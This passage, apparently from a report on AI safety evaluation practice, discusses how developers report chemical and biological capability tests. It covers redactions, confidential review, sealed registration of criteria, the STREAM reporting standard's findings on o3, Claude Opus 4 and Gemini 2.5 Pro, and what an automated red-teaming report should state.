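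Developers also withhold information for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document that has more detail on company secrets and unfinished analyses, as well as information that could help attackers. Labelling each redaction with its reason would let readers tell security redactions from commercial ones. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a report but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

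Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a claim should be weaker when fewer people can check the evidence for it. If the evidence is public, researchers can make the claim at full strength. If a confidential panel has reviewed the evidence, they can make a strong but qualified claim. If no outsider can review it, they can mention the result as context but can't use it to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

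They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to apply this rule to the papers it publishes. Its panel would have five to seven members from government AI institutes and from academics unaffiliated with the developers. Members would serve fixed terms, withdraw from cases involving recent collaborators and record what they opened.

One objection is that confidential review can leak. If each of seven reviewers independently had a 1% chance of causing a leak, the combined risk would be almost 7%. Having them read the material on a secure system, without taking copies, would reduce that risk. Another objection is that companies would stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't allow even confidential review, readers should take that into account when judging its claim. That seems right, but developers publish most of their CBRN conclusions in system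 cards, which no conference reviews, so the principle wouldn't make much difference unless it applied there too.

### Checking results without publishing everything

One compromise is for a trusted third party to run the tests or inspect the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which leaves companies a lot of discretion. SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and published its own report, which gives the dates and states that OpenAI had disabled the external biological filters. Readers can therefore see that the testers had only about a week, which is short for thorough elicitation, but they still have to trust SecureBio's grading.

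Sealed registration lets evaluators prove that they chose their criteria before seeing the results, without publishing the criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, lists it among ways to support transparency when evaluators can't release everything. The evaluators write down the threshold, scoring guide and planned analysis, then add a long random string and run the whole text through a hash function:

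Fingerprint = hash(criteria + random string)

They publish the fingerprint before the test. Afterwards, they show the text to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text would produce a different fingerprint. The random string prevents anyone from working out the text from the fingerprint by guessing. Without it, if the text contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

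Sealed registration doesn't show that the criteria were sensible. A developer could also register ten sets of criteria and reveal only the most convenient one. A public register should therefore require exactly one fingerprint per planned evaluation and a result for every entry. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to disclose unreported tests on earlier versions of a model.

Publishing summary statistics is the simplest option. In the earlier grading example, publishing the table that compares the automated grader's verdicts with the experts', along with the grader's overall pass rate, would let outsiders recalculate the correction and its margin of error without seeing any answers. They couldn't check the experts' judgement, though, so a third party would still need to regrade a sample. Evaluators should avoid publishing very detailed breakdowns by task, because these could show attackers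 where a model is most useful and show developers which questions to train for.

### The STREAM reporting standard

A reporting standard makes it harder to leave out basic information, whether by accident or by choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) presents one for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with feedback from 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover relevance to a threat, test design and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a minimum version of it.

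Under STREAM, developers can omit sensitive details without losing points if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms in the report that it received them. Developers can also black out parts of an example question. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria. None of the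 reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a statement of which specific results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Some omissions changed how readers would interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model outperformed experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the harder version that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, but readers could still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

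All three assessors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They asked the companies to comment. The reports predate the standard, so the results don't show whether developers have followed it since. Nobody appears to have published a newer STREAM assessment, but in August 2026 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* still described evaluations as "frequently opaque in their implementation".

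### What to report about automated red-teaming

The first version of STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift trials. A report on automated red-teaming should include at least the following, shown here with invented details for Heron.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target version | The exact checkpoint, its tools and which safeguards were active | Final April version, trained not to refuse, no filters or web access |
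| Attacker | The model, any special training and how often it refused to write an attempt | An internal model, also used on Heron's predecessor, with no refusals |
| Budget | The number and length of conversations, and the stopping rule | 200 scenarios, ten conversations each, fixed beforehand |
| Grader agreement | Results on a random sample of this model's answers, with both kinds of error | Agreed with experts on 172 of 200; 24 false passes and 4 false fails |
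| Expert baseline | Who the experts were, their time and tools, and their score | 12 biologists, five hours, internet but no AI; 25% correct |
| Last human study | Its date, model, task and result | A laboratory trial the previous August, on a model that scored 55 |

The last row shows how far the human studies lag behind the automated tests. Heron scored 58 on the automated tests, so readers can see that any statement about its uplift in May is a forecast based on a weaker model.
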